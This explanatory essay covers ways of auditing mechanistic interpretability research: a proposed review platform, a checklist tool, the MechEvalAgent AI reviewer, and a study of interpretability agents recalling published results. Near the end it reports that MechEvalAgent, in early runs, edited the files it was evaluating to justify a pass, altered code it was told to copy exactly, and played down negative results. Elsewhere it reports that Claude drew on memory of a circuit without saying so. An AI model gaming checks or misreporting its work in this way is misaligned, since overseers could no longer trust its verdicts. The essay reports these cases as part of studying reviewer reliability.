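Since evidence about experts is often limited, some researchers want to build institutions that produce more of it. In a peer-reviewed proceedings paper published in July 2026, Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers could keep reviewing a claim for as long as anyone was interested in it. The platform would hold contributions too small for a paper, such as a repeated experiment, a failed one, or a question about a single graph. Contributors could also debate there what counts as good practice, and auditors could adopt the guidelines that withstood that debate.

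Each claim would also list the assumptions and results it depends on. If someone refuted one of them, the system would mark the claim as doubtful and alert its followers. For example, when Sheng and Fu found that an overlap between circuits came mostly from how their program broke ties, everyone relying on that overlap would have received a warning. At present, readers find out only if they come across the paper that reports the problem.

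Such a platform would especially help outsiders assess arguments and agreement. They could see which objections remained open and which experiments a claim's supporters had run. But they might rely too heavily on the votes. Users could vote on claims and filter for verified experts, but people who see a high score may add their own vote without checking the claim, so their votes would mostly repeat other people's judgments. Lan and colleagues suggest using a language model to make voters justify their votes, and they intend any scores as suggestions for people to weigh.

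They have not tested the platform yet, and it needs a community to work. They concede that researchers currently gain little prestige from checking other people's work, and hope that public portfolios of reviews would change that. Other fields offer some encouragement, since biologists have minimum reporting standards for experiments that measure gene activity, and doctors have a shared system for grading how certain medical evidence is.

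Lan and colleagues illustrate what an audit could achieve by imagining a study of a model that reads short descriptions of patients and flags possible heart attacks. The study's researchers claim to have found the components responsible by patching activations. Auditors check the prompts and reproduce the main graphs with new random seeds without finding a problem, but they do find one with the measure of success, which is the probability of the answer "urgent".

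An invented example shows why this is a problem. Suppose that patching a component raises the probability of "urgent" from 30% to 40%, which looks like support for the claim. If the probability of "not urgent" rises from 20% to 40% at the same time, because irrelevant words have become less likely, then the model preferred "urgent" before the patch and has no preference after it. In the imagined audit, the auditors compare the two answers, find that several components have little effect or the opposite effect, and reject the study for clinical use. Nobody could have discovered this from the published graphs, so the auditors had to run the model again and calculate something the researchers hadn't.

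### A tool that reads the paper

Lan and colleagues also built a small automatic tool for checking one common kind of claim, that researchers have found a minimal circuit (one with no unnecessary parts). The tool gives a language model the written explanation and a checklist, and the model marks an item as failed if the text doesn't provide clear evidence for it. The items include whether the circuit is sufficient for the task, whether each part is necessary, and whether the researchers tried new data and ran the relevant controls.

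A toy explanation of the Mary-and-John circuit passed eight of the ten items. It failed the two items on repeating the search from several random starting points and trying different ways of breaking ties while removing parts.

But the tool checks whether the text contains evidence, not whether that evidence is correct. The sentence "We removed random sets of heads of the same size, and accuracy barely changed" should pass whether the experiment was sound, contained a bug or never took place. Such a tool would not have flagged Anthropic's faulty diagram of induction heads, because the mistake was in the software behind it.

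Failures on the checklist are therefore more informative than passes. If a paper doesn't mention random starting points, the reader has a good question to ask the researchers, even without having known beforehand that they matter. A pass means only that the researchers say they did something. It will mean even less once people know the list and ask a language model to write a paper that satisfies it. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

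### An AI reviewer that runs the code

Bai and colleagues built MechEvalAgent, a system of AI agents that runs a study's code as well as reading the study. Its inputs are the research plan, the report, the code and data, and a guide to the code. Separate agents then answer 23 yes-or-no questions in three groups.

| Group | Questions | What the agents do |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 9 | Compare the plan, code and results with the conclusions |
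| Reproducibility | 11 | Run the code, repeat the experiments and compare the results |
| Generalisability | 3 | Try the findings on a new model or new data, and the method on a related task |

The agent that repeats the experiments can't see the report, so it can't copy the published numbers. Another agent checks its work. Bai and colleagues ran the whole evaluation three times and counted a study as passing on a question only if it passed all three times.

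MechEvalAgent was tested on 30 pieces of interpretability research. AI agents produced 20 of them, half by retesting published findings and half by investigating open questions, and people wrote the other ten. More than 90% had at least one problem with reproducibility, and 80% had at least one with coherence.

Running the code revealed problems that readers could not have found from the reports alone. In one study of how a model predicts acronyms, the reported correlation was 0.66, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention. In a paper by human researchers on removing knowledge from language models, the published code lacked the scripts for two of the reported experiments. Other problems were visible in the reports themselves. One agent wrote that its results strongly supported a circuit for the Mary-and-John task, although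 the circuit retained −4.2% of the original effect, which means it pushed slightly towards the wrong name.

#### How good were its judgements?

Human experts answered the same questions as MechEvalAgent, and their answers agreed about 81% to 89% of the time, depending on the group. Most answers were passes, though. The experts found 87 failures in nearly 700 judgements (thirty studies with up to 23 questions each). An evaluator that answered "pass" to every question without reading the studies would probably have agreed with the experts more than 80% of the time too.

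A more informative result is that MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures the experts had identified. It also reported 51 that the experts hadn't, which Bai and colleagues describe as issues that human reviewers missed. Whether Bai and colleagues are right makes a large difference, as shown by the two extreme cases, which both assume that the experts' 87 were real.

| | If all 51 were real | If all 51 were false alarms |
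|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 138 | 87 |
| Found by MechEvalAgent | 118 (86%) | 67 (77%) |
| Found by the experts | 87 (63%) | 87 (100%) |
| False alarms by MechEvalAgent | 0 of 118 | 51 of 118 (43%) |

The experts also rated the agents' assessments at least 4.7 out of 5 on average, which suggests that many of the extra failures were real. But some disagreements came from different interpretations of the questions. For example, MechEvalAgent counted it as a failure when code repeated the same block for different inputs, and the experts didn't.

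The experts were three of the paper's own authors, and each study was reviewed by only one of them, so we don't know how often two experts would have agreed. MechEvalAgent would be about as good as a second expert if experts agreed 80% of the time, but much worse if they agreed 98% of the time. A stronger test would have outside specialists judge all 138 failures, disputed and undisputed, without knowing who had reported each one.

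MechEvalAgent was faster than the experts, who took 2.2 hours per study on average. It usually took less than half an hour for studies by agents and about an hour for studies by people. It also caught a mistake by an expert, who had criticised a study for switching to GPT-2 Medium without a reason, when the code made the switch only after a model had failed to load. But MechEvalAgent missed that a report presented a neuron's value as an average over several translation tasks when it came from only one. An expert noticed this overstatement, which is the kind a lay reader would most want to know about.

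### When the AI already knows the answer

One can measure how good an AI system is at research by checking whether it reaches the same conclusions as published studies. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* and found that a good score can have several explanations.

Researchers built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it the parts of known circuits from six published analyses, such as the attention heads behind the Mary-and-John task. To work out what each part does, the agent proposed explanations, designed experiments and revised its ideas based on the results, calling its research tools 6,382 times in total. A second model, GPT-5, then compared the agent's explanations with those in the published analyses.

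The agent did fairly well, but only about as well as a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanation in one go. The score measured only the final answer, so the agent's tests of its ideas on new sentences didn't count towards it.

Some of the human answers were also doubtful. Researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. An evaluator that treats the published label as correct would have marked the agent down for finding this problem.

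The most awkward problem was that the models could remember published results. When the researchers asked Claude about the Mary-and-John circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed individual heads and their functions. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled the circuit. During the research itself, however, Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task. It mostly avoided the original paper's vocabulary and even got some of the heads wrong, so a person reading its explanations would have had little reason to suspect that it might be drawing on memory. On another task, Claude showed no sign of remembering the paper but could still guess an explanation close to the published one.

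To find out how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues gradually replaced its experimental results with shuffled ones. If it had only been reciting the paper, the shuffling would have made no difference. Its accuracy fell sharply once shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so memory can't explain all of its accuracy. The lack of a sharp drop at lower levels could mean either that the agent filled the gaps from memory or that it could still detect the pattern through the noise.

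This affects how much we can conclude from MechEvalAgent. Its 30 studies include work on the Mary-and-John circuit, and it runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Hiding the report from the replicating agent doesn't remove what the model learned in training. But MechEvalAgent objected to a report's claim to have confirmed that circuit on the basis of −4.2%, so in this case familiarity with the famous result didn't stop it from looking at the evidence.

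#### Swapping heads instead of asking experts

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs neither human labels nor an AI judge. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They swap the weights of every pair of heads in a circuit, measure how much the output changes, and treat two heads as close if it changes little. A good grouping should put close heads in the same group and distant heads in different ones. They score how well a grouping does this on a scale from −1 to 1.

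For the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2, random groups scored −0.28, the original researchers' groups 0.21 and the agent's groups 0.03 on average. So the experts had found real structure, and the agent less of it. In four of the five tasks tested, groups that agreed more with the experts' also tended to score higher, but in the fifth, agreement and score were barely related.

A lay reader can understand this evidence without having to trust anybody's label. But the test measures only the grouping. If researchers correctly grouped three heads but described all three wrongly, the score would be the same. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept that leaves several of the problems they found unsolved.

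### Can a reader check the checker?

An AI reviewer adds another link to Hardwig's chain, because the reader now relies on the reviewer and on the people who say it is reliable. These people may also be less independent of one another than they seem. Bai and colleagues thank three of the eight researchers behind *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* for helpful discussions, so the two groups were in contact. There is nothing wrong with that, and it may have improved both papers.

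An AI reviewer can acquire a track record much faster than a person can. Specialists could give it a mix of sound studies and studies with planted errors, then publish how many errors it caught and how many sound studies it rejected, which any reader can understand. For studies of circuits, some of the test material already exists. Lan and colleagues point to InterpBench, a set of 86 partly artificial transformers whose circuits researchers know because they put them there. A reviewer that accepts false accounts of these circuits shouldn't be the final judge of claims about Claude. Rejecting them is a necessary test but not a sufficient one, because real models are far messier and planted errors may be easier to find than unintentional ones.

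The reviewer also needs to be monitored while it works. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was evaluating to justify a pass, despite instructions not to. It sometimes altered code it was told to copy exactly, or played down negative results. Bai and colleagues responded by restricting its access to files and tracking every change, and report that stricter instructions nearly solved the problem. Someone who saw only the list of passes could not have distinguished an edited study from a sound one.

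It is harder to decide whom to rely on when the developer also supplies the reviewer. Suppose Anthropic publishes a claim about Claude's activations and a reader asks Claude to assess it. Even if Claude doesn't favour Anthropic, its training may have given it the same assumptions as Anthropic's researchers, for instance about what an active feature means. If so, it will tend to approve their claims whether or not the assumptions are correct. The second fraction in Goldman's formula is then close to 1, and Claude's approval adds almost nothing to Anthropic's. Repeating the review doesn't help if every run shares the same assumptions.

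Bai and colleagues suggest that combining different models could make the evaluation more robust. This should reduce the effect of any one model's quirks and, if the models come from different companies, of bias toward a developer. It helps less with errors that come from material all the models were trained on. Claude and GPT-5, for example, both recalled the Mary-and-John circuit.

An AI reviewer's objections are more useful to a reader than its approval, because an objection can point to something other people can check. When MechEvalAgent objected to the correlation in the acronym study, anyone who reads a little Python could open the code and find the line that selects the first 20 examples. When it reported that a notebook file was broken, a programmer could try to open it. If the same system approved a claim about Claude's activations after seeing only the data Anthropic chose to provide,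 the reader would have no line of code to look up.
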